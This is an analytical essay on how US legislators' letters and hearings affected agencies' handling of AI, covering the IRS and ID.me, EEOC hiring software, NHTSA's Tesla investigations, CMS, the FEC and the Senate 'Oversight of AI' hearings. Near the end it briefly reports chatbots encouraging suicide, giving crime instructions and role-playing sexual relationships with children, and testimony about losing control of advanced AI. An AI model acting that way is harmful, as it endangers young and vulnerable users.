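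Federal agencies must list the AI systems they use, including those of contractors, and the IRS has its own rules for reviewing them. GAO's audit also found that, despite the uproar, the IRS had still not listed ID.me as of March 2025, and the official who worked with the company did not know that the rules might apply. GAO did the audit at the request of the Republican chair of a House tax subcommittee, long after the story had left the news. The IRS agreed to fix the omission.

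### Why the IRS could move in days

The IRS could act quickly because it was ID.me's customer. When senators asked the FTC and the EEOC in 2018 to act on biased facial recognition, those agencies would have had to write guidance, open a case or issue a rule to get a company to change its product, and the company could have fought them in court. The IRS only had to amend an order, which it did within the month. ID.me, which hoped to keep its federal customers, changed its service as well.

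The speed of the IRS's response also depended on what it had to give up. The agency still had to check identity, because thieves use stolen personal details to claim other people's refunds, but it could make the selfie optional because it already had another way to check. Rettig told senators in May 2022 that about 70% of people passed ID.me's checks, compared with about 40% under the previous system. An agency that believes a tool helps it do its job will usually look for the smallest change that ends the complaints.

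### Airport face scans

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has conceded much less. Its checkpoint cameras compare a traveller's face with the photo on an identity document. In February 2023 five senators, including Merkley, urged it to halt the programme, then running at 16 airports. The TSA replied, and has repeated since, that travellers may decline the scan and have an officer check their document instead, and that it deletes most photos soon after a match. It kept expanding the programme, which passed 80 airports in 2024, and planned to reach more than 400.

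The TSA already offered, at least on paper, the kind of opt-out that the IRS agreed to in 2022. Senators could therefore ask for clearer signs and better-trained officers, which would change little, or for an end to face scans. The TSA would not accept an end to the scans, because verifying passengers' identities is one of its central duties and it considers the cameras a better way to do it. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators instead asked the Senate's leaders to restrict the programme through a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's powers, but Congress passed the bill without the restriction.

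In November 2024 twelve senators, again from both parties, asked the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, for an independent investigation of how accurate the system was and whether it protected passengers' privacy. Early in 2025 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told them his office would audit whether the technology improved security while protecting privacy.

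That was a quicker result than two years of letters to the TSA had produced, but of a different sort. An inspector general can demand the agency's records, which a senator writing alone cannot, and can test the agency's claims about its own system. He can only recommend changes, though, and he decides whether to take up a request at all. The larger benefit may come later, if the audit gives a committee the evidence it needs to hold a hearing. Most of the problems covered in Feinstein's study of hearings came from inspectors general's reports.

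Customs and Border Protection contrasts even more sharply with the IRS. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley noted in February 2022 that Merkley and Blunt had written to the border agency a month earlier about facial recognition for people entering and leaving the country, within weeks of their complaint to the IRS about the same technology. The IRS made its scans optional, but the border agency kept its system, and in October 2025 its parent department issued a rule extending photographs to all non-citizens on entry and exit. Border officials could point out that Congress had passed laws calling for biometric checks on foreign travellers.

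### Grants for predictive policing

Letters to the Justice Department about predictive policing produced even less. Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes and arrests to forecast where crimes will happen or who may be involved. Critics object that the records partly reflect where officers have patrolled, so the software can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. In April 2021 Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, led a letter asking the department which police forces had bought such tools with federal grants and whether it had checked the tools for discrimination.

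The department answered that it had no specific records showing whether police had spent money from its main local grant programme on predictive tools. In January 2024 Wyden, Clarke and several colleagues wrote again, asking the department to stop funding the software until it could make sure that police were not using it to discriminate, which civil rights law forbids recipients of federal money to do. The department announced no halt. In December 2024 it published a report on AI in criminal justice that discussed the risks of predictive policing, but President Biden had ordered a report covering the subject in October 2023, before the second letter.

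The Justice Department had neither bought nor run the software. To meet the demand, it would have had to set new conditions for thousands of local police forces, find out what they were buying, and be ready to withhold money from those that broke the rules. It also faced far less public pressure than the IRS. Millions of taxpayers knew that someone wanted a picture of their face, but people stopped by the police because a program marked the street as high-risk will probably never learn the reason, so they have nothing to report to a senator's office.

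## Letters asking regulators to act against companies

The IRS could satisfy its critics by changing what it bought. In most letters about AI, legislators make a harder request, that a regulator force a company to change a product or practice the company wants to keep. To do that, the regulator needs legal authority over the conduct, evidence from complaints or its own data collection, and staff who can examine software and defend their findings in court. Its head must also want to assign those staff to this problem rather than another. A letter can add a little evidence and may sway an undecided head, but it cannot provide legal authority or staff.

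### Hiring software and the EEOC

On 17 September 2018, Democratic Senators Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the EEOC, the job discrimination agency, about software that analyses job applicants' faces (Petersen, 2018, *Senators Express Concern Over Discriminatory Implications of Facial Recognition Tech*). In their main example, reprinted in Privacy SOS's *Senators join activists, shareholders, and tech workers in demanding answers*, a Black woman applies to a company that scores candidates on how closely their mannerisms resemble those of its top managers. The software may misread her face. If most of the managers are white men, the mannerisms may also have nothing to do with doing the job well, and the score makes an old bias look objective.

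Senate Democrats asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether it had received complaints about facial recognition tools and what an employer would have to prove to defend using one. They also urged it to write guidelines for employers, according to HR Policy Association's *Senate Democrats Demand EEOC Guidelines on Facial Recognition Technologies* (2018).

Harris sent two more letters at the same time. With Senators Richard Blumenthal, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden, she asked the FTC whether a company deceives its customers by selling facial recognition without disclosing the system's biases. With Booker and Representative Cedric Richmond, she asked the FBI whether it had carried out GAO's 2016 recommendations on the accuracy of the bureau's own facial recognition system. The agencies had about two weeks to answer. Her office said it wanted regulators to signal to companies that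 they were paying attention, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. Senator calls on regulators to consider bias in facial recognition*.

The EEOC issued no guidelines. The FTC held hearings on algorithms that November, but it had planned them before the senators wrote. Harris had asked the FTC to imagine a shop's facial recognition system mistaking a Black woman for a thief. In December 2023, five years after the letter, the FTC brought a similar case. It barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, alleging that its software had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as likely shoplifters. A 2020 Reuters investigation that exposed Rite Aid's system is a more likely cause of the case than the letter, since it gave the FTC a company to pursue.

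The next letter to the EEOC, sent by ten Democratic senators on 8 December 2020, was more precise. The senators expected employers to use more hiring software as they rehired after pandemic closures, and wanted to know what the commission could do about it. They asked whether it had ever investigated such a tool, and whether it could obtain employers' software and applicant data, test them for bias and publish the results even if nobody had complained (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Colleagues Call on EEOC to Clarify Authority to Investigate Bias*, 2020). They also asked what further powers or money it would need, and whether it had followed up its 2016 public meeting on big data in hiring with any guidance.

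The EEOC (2021) replied on 15 January through an official in its communications office. As far as the commission knew, nobody had ever filed a charge, the formal complaint that opens an EEOC case, over these technologies. The commission could conduct studies, but courts would enforce its subpoenas only in connection with a charge, and employers were unlikely to hand over data that might later be used against them. The software might also contain trade secrets. Even a good study might reveal little about other employers, because many tools compare applicants with a company's own successful staff, so the same product could exclude women at one company and not at another. The official confirmed that the commission had issued no guidance specific to hiring software, and did not name any extra powers or resources that would help.

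Several of these are real obstacles, and they reinforce each other. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they don't file charges. The senators had already quoted a 2016 review in which the commission said the same about hiring tests. Without a charge, the commission cannot compel anyone to produce the evidence. But any EEOC commissioner can file a charge without waiting for a worker to complain. The reply mentioned such charges only as a reason for employers to keep their data to themselves. The commission's inaction was therefore partly a choice, though a commissioner would still have needed some facts to allege.

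### What changed under a new chair

Five days after the reply, Joe Biden became president and replaced the EEOC's chair, Janet Dhillon, with Charlotte Burrows, who was already a commissioner. In October 2021 Burrows announced an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness, for which the EEOC (2021) planned an internal working group, sessions with interested groups, research on how employers used the tools, and guidance. In May 2022 the commission published guidance on how software could unlawfully screen out people with disabilities. In May 2023 it published guidance on how employers should check software for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes far more people of one race or sex than another. Such a practice is illegal unless the employer can show that it is related to the job. Even a job-related practice is illegal if a fairer alternative would serve as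 well.

Legislators from Burrows's party kept writing to her, but now mostly to encourage her. In December 2022 Representative Bobby Scott, chair of the House labour committee, praised the commission's work and told her more remained to be done. The commission's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028 then made technology in hiring a priority.

The commission had reached its first settlement over hiring software in August 2023, shortly before it adopted that plan. iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China, agreed to pay $365,000 after its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 applicants in all, according to the EEOC (2023). K-12 Dive reported that one applicant was rejected immediately after giving her real date of birth. About a day later she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise the same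 details, and the company offered her an interview.

News outlets called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination case, but the software only compared dates of birth with a cutoff. *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, notes that the commission's complaint never alleged any use of AI. The case also shows how much the EEOC depends on luck. An applicant had to suspect why she was rejected and find a way to test it, and her test worked because the rule was so crude. If a machine-learning model had given her a low score based on hundreds of factors, changing one of them might have revealed nothing. iTutorGroup rejected these applicants in March and April 2020, before the second letter, so the letter did not prompt their complaints.

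The letters came before the initiative. The commission had already looked into the subject at its 2016 meeting but, by its own account, had produced no specific guidance since. When it announced the initiative, it traced the work to that meeting and to training its investigators received in 2021, and it did not mention any legislator.

Other agencies changed course at about the same time. In the April 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues listed what each of their four agencies had done. The consumer finance bureau had told lenders that a model's complexity was no excuse for breaking the law, the Justice Department had argued in court that fair housing law covered tenant-screening software, and the FTC had warned companies about biased tools. Biden's appointees led all four agencies, so the change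 of president can explain a shift on that scale, which letters to the EEOC cannot.

Burrows also heard much the same request from outside Congress. In July 2021, three months before the initiative, civil rights groups wrote to the EEOC, urging it to publish informal guidance encouraging employers and software vendors to test for discrimination. *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024), which the American Civil Liberties Union and five other groups sent to Burrows, describes that letter. The senators may have made it easier for her to choose the subject, but she probably would have chosen it anyway.

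Events from January 2025 onward support that reading. President Trump removed Burrows from the commission that month and made Andrea Lucas acting chair, the ABA Journal notes. Cullen (2025) reported on 27 January, in *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website*, that the AI material was already gone. According to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), the commission took down both guidance documents, along with a tip sheet for workers and a fact sheet on wearable devices that monitor staff.

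Lucas could do this quickly because the commissioners had never voted on the guidance. Burrows had no Democratic majority until August 2023, so a vote on either document might have failed, and she issued both as "technical assistance", which doesn't require a vote. The civil rights groups had asked her in 2024 to put formal guidance to a vote, mainly so that courts and employers would take it more seriously. A vote would also have protected it for a while. The commissioners had voted on the enforcement plan, and it stayed in force because Trump's removals left too few commissioners to replace it.

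The protection lasted until June 2026. In April 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. That September the EEOC told its field offices to close, by the end of the month, every investigation that depended on the theory, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It also eliminated the jobs of many of the statisticians and economists who would have analysed hiring software. On 4 June 2026 the EEOC (2026) adopted a new enforcement plan, promising not to bring any disparate impact lawsuits. AI does not appear in the plan, according to Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026), lawyers who advise employers. Later in the year, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission was also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on hiring tests.

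Congress did not change the civil rights statute. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the test under the statute is still whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Workers, state attorneys general and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. But Seyfarth notes that lawyers for workers have often avoided large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of finding the people an employer turned away. The commission's work on AI grew under one chair and ended under the next, and a future chair who wanted to revive it would have to hire experts again.

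### Tesla's driver assistance

NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, has more evidence to work with. Drivers send it complaints, often with video, and since June 2021 it has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. Senators Edward Markey and Blumenthal have written repeatedly about two such systems made by Tesla, Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both can steer, brake and accelerate, but a driver has to supervise them.

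The senators have more than once suggested that their letters led NHTSA to act. In a June press release, the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) listed two examples. The senators wrote to the agency in April 2024, and "shortly after" it opened an investigation into Autopilot. They wrote again in September 2025 about Teslas at railway crossings, and NHTSA "later opened an investigation into the issue".

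The first example is weak because NHTSA was checking the result of its own work. In their April 2024 letter the senators urged the agency to be cautious about letting autonomous vehicles onto public roads. A week later NHTSA began to examine whether a December 2023 recall of two million Teslas had fixed Autopilot. That recall came out of an investigation the agency had opened in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Cars with the fix had since crashed.

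In the second example, NBC News reported on 16 September 2025 that at least six Tesla owners had experienced crashes or near misses at railway lines while using FSD. On 29 September the senators cited the story in a letter asking NHTSA for an immediate formal investigation (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2025). They complained that the agency had so far only acknowledged the incidents and contacted Tesla. On 7 October NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars. Two days later the senators issued a statement headlined *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla's Full-Self Driving System* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2025), and the headline went on to say that this came "After Letter from Senators Markey and Blumenthal".

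NHTSA's record opening the investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists owners' complaints, manufacturers' crash reports and media reports as what prompted it, but not the senators' letter. The media reports, which NHTSA identified separately, came from *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes*, and did not include the NBC story.

The agency also had a different main concern, Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and it had 58 reports of traffic violations, according to AP's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025). Its staff are unlikely to have gathered and sorted those reports in eight days.

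The letter probably did not start the investigation, but it may have affected its scope. NHTSA also said that it would look at how FSD behaves at railway crossings, as the senators had asked, although crossings were a small part of the evidence it described. NBC's story could have led NHTSA to include crossings without the letter, and an agency about to investigate traffic signals might have included them anyway.

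NHTSA continued investigating Tesla in December 2025, when it sent the company a formal demand for data, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). A later NHTSA record shows that the agency has also moved an investigation it opened in October 2024, into how FSD copes with poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. This more thorough stage can lead to a recall. The senators have sometimes claimed less influence over the agency. In a statement on braking faults, the Office of Senator Edward Markey commended NHTSA for an investigation that was already under way.

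The same two senators got much less from the FTC. On 18 August 2021, days after NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation, they asked the FTC to investigate whether Tesla's advertising misled drivers about what its cars could do. Roll Call (2021) reported that an FTC spokesman confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment. The FTC already had reason to investigate. In 2018 two consumer groups had complained about the same marketing after two fatal crashes, and NHTSA had asked the FTC to investigate Tesla's safety claims.

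The FTC announced no case in the next four years. It probably did not lack legal authority, since policing misleading advertising is central to its work. A similar case also succeeded in California, where the motor vehicle department accused Tesla of false advertising in 2022 and an administrative judge ruled for the department in 2025. The FTC has not given a reason. It may have judged the evidence too thin, preferred to leave Tesla to NHTSA, or wanted its lawyers on other work. Regulators seldom announce that they have decided against a case, so a legislator whose letter fails may never learn why.

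### Insurers' algorithms in Medicare Advantage

More than half of the people on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, are covered by Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run and the government pays for. Some insurers use software to help decide how long to pay for care. One widely criticised tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient should stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with earlier patients. In March 2023 the health news site STAT reported that insurers were using such estimates to stop paying for the care of patients whose doctors said they still needed it.

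In early November 2023 about thirty House Democrats, led by Judy Chu and Jerrold Nadler, asked CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to watch more closely how insurers use software in coverage decisions. They wanted CMS to collect more data on denials and check whether the software's recommendations matched Medicare's coverage rules. On 6 February 2024 CMS told insurers in a memo that they could use software to help make a decision but remained responsible for the result. An insurer would break the rules if it relied on an algorithm that drew on a large dataset and ignored the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes.

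The memo came three months after the letter and dealt with the same problem, but in it CMS was explaining a rule that already existed. CMS had proposed the rule in December 2022, before STAT's story, and completed it in April 2023, seven months before the members of Congress wrote. The rule requires plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to judge medical need by the individual patient's circumstances. When CMS published it, the agency warned insurers against using algorithms that did not account for those circumstances. The rule took effect for coverage in 2024, a natural time for CMS to answer insurers' questions about it.

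CMS also already had evidence from the health department's inspector general, who found in April 2022 that 13% of a sample of advance-approval requests that plans had denied met Medicare's coverage rules. Hospitals and nursing homes lose income when a plan stops paying, so they had a reason to complain. They also have staff who know the coverage rules and see many denials, whereas a job applicant sees only one rejection. The letter may have prompted CMS to spell out what the rule meant for software, or to do it sooner, but it played no part in the rule itself.

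CMS also has strong leverage over insurers because, like ID.me with the IRS, they work for it under contract. It can audit plans, fine them and stop them from enrolling new members. Unlike the IRS, though, it has to bind a whole industry and cannot simply amend one order.

Even so, CMS did not go much beyond its original rule. In November 2024 it proposed specific safeguards for insurers' use of AI to ensure equal access to care. Trump took office two months later, and in April 2025 the agency left the proposal out of its final rule. The 2023 requirement to consider each patient individually remained in force. CMS had adopted that requirement through the full process of proposal, comment and publication, so a new administration could not delete it the way the EEOC deleted its web pages.

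### Deepfakes and the election commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, had the weakest powers. It has six commissioners, no more than three of whom can belong to one party, and it needs four votes to write a rule. In May 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to regulate deepfakes, meaning deceptive AI-made images, video and audio, of candidates. The group argued that a candidate who used AI to show a rival saying something the rival never said was breaking a law that forbids candidates to fraudulently misrepresent themselves as speaking or acting for an opponent.

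The FEC deadlocked in June over whether to seek public comment on the petition. That month Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist unpopular with many Republicans. In July Public Citizen filed a new petition, and about fifty Democrats in Congress, led by Representative Adam Schiff, urged the FEC to reconsider. On 10 August the commission voted to take comments.

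The legislators therefore seem to have got what they asked for within a month. But their letter arrived alongside the new petition, in which Public Citizen explained more fully why it thought the commission had the authority to act. The fake images had also made the problem less hypothetical. Agreeing to take comments also committed the commissioners to nothing, so Republican commissioners who doubted that the law covered deepfakes could still vote for it.

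In September 2024, weeks before the presidential election, the FEC declined to write a rule on AI. It instead issued an interpretation that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. Commissioners explained that the law does not mention AI or authorise the commission to regulate a type of technology, that they lacked technical expertise, and that they thought it better to see how campaigns used AI first.

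The legal objection had some merit. The old ban targets people who pretend to act for another candidate, and a campaign that openly publishes a fake video of its opponent may not be doing that. The ban also covers only candidates and their employees or agents, so an independent group could make the same video without breaking it. Supporters of a rule could reply that the commission only had to clarify how the ban applied to the clearest cases, as it partly did. But with three commissioners from each party, a letter signed only by Democrats was unlikely to win the needed fourth vote.

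Another agency acted quickly when the law fitted better. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-made voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law restricting such calls. The law already used that word, so the ruling required little reinterpretation. The commission had also begun an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November, and state attorneys general had asked it to read the law this way. The ruling restricted unwanted calls but did not cover deepfakes that campaigns put in television advertisements or post online.

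### Algorithmic pricing

Lawmakers' requests about algorithmic pricing, in which companies use customers' data to set individual prices, built on a study the FTC had already begun. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight companies to supply information about the practice for a 6(b) study. It published early findings in January 2025, days before the change of administration. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair that month, had opposed releasing them so soon.

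Late in 2025 senators from both parties urged the FTC to reopen its investigation, citing airlines in particular, according to MoFo. One pricing inquiry became public around that time, but it concerned groceries. In December two advocacy groups published an experiment in which several hundred volunteers checked prices on the delivery service Instacart at the same time and often saw different prices for the same item. Later that month Reuters reported that the FTC had demanded information from Instacart about its pricing software. Instacart ended the price tests within days.

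The experiment probably did more than the senators to prompt the FTC's demand to Instacart. A shopper overcharged because of an algorithm cannot see what others paid, but the volunteers compared their screens and produced evidence that no single customer had. The agency had just announced a $60 million settlement with Instacart over other practices, including its claims about delivery fees, but had not accused the company of breaking the law with the price tests. Publicity may therefore have mattered as much as the law in ending the tests.

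The wider request has had less visible effect. MoFo's spring 2026 survey of congressional investigations mentions the senators' letter but no new FTC study. It also lists a House Oversight Committee investigation into pricing by online transport, travel and delivery platforms. That committee's majority can subpoena companies directly, so it does not need the FTC to gather the facts, but it cannot order a company to change its prices.

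### Why some requests moved an agency

When an agency acted soon after a letter, it usually already had what it needed to decide. NHTSA had dozens of incident reports, and CMS had a finished rule. This is partly because legislators tend to write when a problem is in the news, and the agency sees the same news, often along with the complaints behind it.

The size of the request mattered too. CMS only had to explain to insurers what an existing rule required, which it could do by memo. NHTSA could add railway crossings to an investigation it was opening anyway. Senators asked the EEOC for guidance on a new technology and the FEC for a rule based on a disputed reading of its statute, both of which the agencies' leaders would have to defend. The EEOC issued the guidance when it had a chair who wanted to, but the FEC never got the fourth vote it needed.

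Even an agency head who wants to act can't do much without evidence, which depends heavily on who can see the harm. A Tesla driver knows when the car runs a red light, and a nursing home knows when an insurer stops paying, but job applicants and shoppers usually don't know they have been harmed. The EEOC's first AI case therefore depended on a woman who had applied twice with different birth dates, and the Instacart inquiry depended on volunteers who compared prices. Letters about hidden harms are more likely to fail unless someone outside government has already found the evidence.

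Legislators could ask agencies for better evidence instead of a particular investigation. The 2020 letter to the EEOC partly did this. The senators asked how the commission could study hiring tools without a complaint, and learned of a legal obstacle that Congress could remove by letting the commission demand data without a charge. In June 2026, Markey and Blumenthal similarly urged NHTSA to require companies to report more. They also asked whether the agency had checked Tesla's claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. They noted that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, while NHTSA's reporting order uses thirty seconds.

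## Hearings, and the case of chatbots and children

A regulator can ignore a letter without the public noticing. A hearing is harder to ignore because witnesses testify on camera and the committee publishes what they said. But a hearing's influence is easy to overestimate. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. Five days later, three parents told a Senate subcommittee what chatbots had done to their children. The orders came first, so the testimony could not have led to them, though someone reading about both a year later could easily assume it did.

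### How a committee puts a hearing together

The chair picks the subject of a hearing, and staff do most of the preparation. They find and interview witnesses and draft questions for members, so members often know roughly what they will hear. The minority party usually chooses at least one witness, because the rules of both chambers entitle it to call some. Committees normally announce a hearing at least a week ahead. Witnesses submit a written statement and summarise it aloud in about five minutes, and then members take turns to question them, usually for five minutes each.

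Such short turns make it hard to pursue a point. A reluctant witness can talk until the time runs out, and members often use their minutes to promote their own proposals. At a House hearing on chatbots, transcribed in Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, Representative Yvette Clarke used part of her time to argue for her bill on algorithms in housing, employment and education. Often the most useful thing a member can get is a definite promise or admission to quote later. Members can also send written questions after the hearing, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript.

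After the hearing, the chair may demand documents, members may introduce a bill, and any officials who testified may have to keep a promise before they next appear. Feinstein's finding that repeated problems fell by 18.5% came from hearings on matters that auditors or editorial writers had blamed on an agency. No federal regulator testified at the best-known Senate hearings on AI.

When a regulator does testify, it has a reason to show progress on what the committee cares about. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to the Senate Commerce Committee in April, opens with the TAKE IT DOWN Act and thanks the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and Senator Amy Klobuchar for getting it passed. The act required online platforms to start removing intimate images from 19 May 2026, and the FTC told senators that it was building a website for complaints and looking for staff with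 the right skills. Unlike the thanks, the website and new staff cost the agency money, and Congress had set a legal deadline for them.

Members also learn much of what they know about a new subject from witnesses. The political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. They found that some types of witness give committees more analytical testimony than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which ones they invite. A chair who wants to build a case will tend to invite people who support it, so a witness list is a poor guide to what experts in general think.

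### Who testified about AI in 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Democrats controlled the Senate, and Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. The first three hearings dealt with how to regulate AI in general. The others covered journalism, election deepfakes, and the views of people who had worked in the industry.

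Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings to see how the technology industry influences legislators' ideas. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, went through 15 hours of recorded testimony, marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. Leach looked for ideas that witnesses and senators shared, especially those that relied on a belief in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest.

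Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that ten of sixteen were industry representatives. But the paper's method section and appendix both give 21 witnesses. The appendix labels eight of them only as industry. Five came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and three ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media. Leach also gives an industry label to two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, which brings the total to ten of 21, or 48%. The label fits both poorly, since Marcus is a well-known critic of the big AI companies and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

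Counting everyone whose label mentions the industry, past or present, raises the total to thirteen, or 62%. But the three people this adds, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders, all came to the last hearing to warn senators about the industry. The industry's share is between 38% and 62%, depending on who counts, and "overwhelmingly" is too strong even for the highest figure. Leach does not explain the figure of sixteen. Leaving out the four witnesses on journalism and New Hampshire's secretary of state would give that number, but none of those five worked in technology, so dropping them would inflate the industry's share.

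The list does support a narrower complaint, that none of the 21 testified as someone whom software had turned down for a job, misidentified or denied care. The closest were publishers and broadcasters, who objected to AI companies using their work without payment, and the New Hampshire official, whose voters had received the calls imitating Biden's voice.

### Did talk of benefits push harms aside?

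Leach found three ideas that ran through the testimony and the senators' remarks. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, though current systems could not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The second was that nobody can stop AI from spreading. William Dally of NVIDIA told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he did not think it would happen. Leach calls the third AI nationalism, the belief that American companies' AI spreads American values and that regulating it the way China does would betray those values.

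Leach's claim that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up does not fit the dates. Senator Cory Booker talked about the genie and the bottle at the first hearing, in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Senator Chris Coons raised China's values at the same hearing, eleven months before Rijul Gupta, who ran one of the synthetic media companies, warned against the Chinese approach. Leach dates one of Dally's remarks about keeping the American lead to the first hearing, but Dally testified only at the third. The senators and witnesses may both have been repeating what people in Washington were already saying about technology.

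The paper's larger claim is that promises of future benefits pushed present harms out of view. It supports this with quotations that Leach considers representative, but doesn't count how often anyone discussed benefits or harms. A search for shared beliefs about progress will also tend to miss passages about fraud or discrimination. One of the quotations suggests the opposite of the paper's claim. At the second hearing, Blumenthal said of AI's productive uses, "we haven't really talked about them much".

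The hearings also spent considerable time on present harms. Blumenthal opened the first with a recording of his own voice that software had faked, and the hearings on journalism and election deepfakes dealt with existing problems. Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power, yet Altman proposed at the first hearing that a new agency license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for such a licensing body. Critics reasonably objected that licences would mostly protect companies large enough to afford them, but proposing a licensing system is different from refusing to regulate.

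Leach openly dislikes the industry, and the paper assumes that AI models copy without understanding and will never live up to their makers' promises. The quotations are still useful to a reader who doubts this, because they show that senators sometimes repeated companies' hopes without the companies' own caveats. Blumenthal, for example, listed curing cancer among AI's uses and left out Altman's qualification. The witness list is better evidence of a gap than the themes are, because it shows which kinds of harm had no witness to describe them.

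### Warnings of catastrophe and who acted on them

Many of the witnesses' fears were also about the future. Altman told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks, and he asked for mandatory testing of powerful new models. Bengio and Russell warned at the same hearing that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves. In September 2024 Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told senators that AI able to match people at most work could arrive in as little as three years, and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He also described periods when weak security would have let hundreds of OpenAI's engineers steal its most advanced models.

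No agency appears to have acted because of this testimony. The FTC did investigate OpenAI in 2023, but reporters revealed the investigation twelve days before Amodei spoke, and it concerned false statements about real people and the security of users' data.

Federal action on catastrophic risk came mainly from the White House. Biden's staff obtained safety promises from seven companies four days before Amodei testified. That October, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. In September 2024, eight days before Saunders testified, Commerce proposed a rule to require these reports regularly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

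The hearings may have made these steps easier to defend, since senators from both parties had heard the same warnings and seemed to take them seriously. But Congress did not pass the licensing plan, so senators worried about biological weapons had no regulator to press, while those worried about chatbots and children could turn to the FTC.

### From the first reports to the FTC's orders

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users, even children. In May the *Washington Post* published an article about teenagers sexting with AI. On 4 June, at the FTC's workshop on children and technology, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak called for a 6(b) study of companion chatbots, according to Claims Journal's *FTC to Review AI Chatbot Risks With Focus on Privacy Harms* (2025). She mentioned cases in which chatbots had given young users instructions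 for crimes, encouraged suicide or role-played sexual relationships.

The written version of Holyoak's speech, *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy* (2025), carries a note that the views are hers and not necessarily the commission's. In it she thanked two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Katie Britt, who were also speaking that day. Later in June, more than 20 consumer groups complained to the FTC and state attorneys general about chatbots that posed as therapists, according to *FTC prepares to grill AI companies over impact on children, WSJ reports* (Varghese, Sriram and Lamba, 2025).

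On 14 August Reuters published the contents of an internal Meta document that let chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report* (Godoy, 2025) describes how Hawley and another Republican senator demanded a congressional investigation the same day. Hawley now chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, so he could start one himself. He did so the next morning in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Office of Senator Hawley, *Kids Deserve Protection*, 2025). He asked for documents that might show whether Meta's products exposed children to exploitation and whether the company had misled the public.

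On 19 August, a bipartisan group of senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg. They asked Meta to bar advertising targeted at minors, set up a system for referring users to mental health care, and spend more on studying how chatbots affect children's development, according to *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). The published text also cites a second Reuters story of 14 August, about a retiree who never came home after a Meta chatbot invited him to meet.

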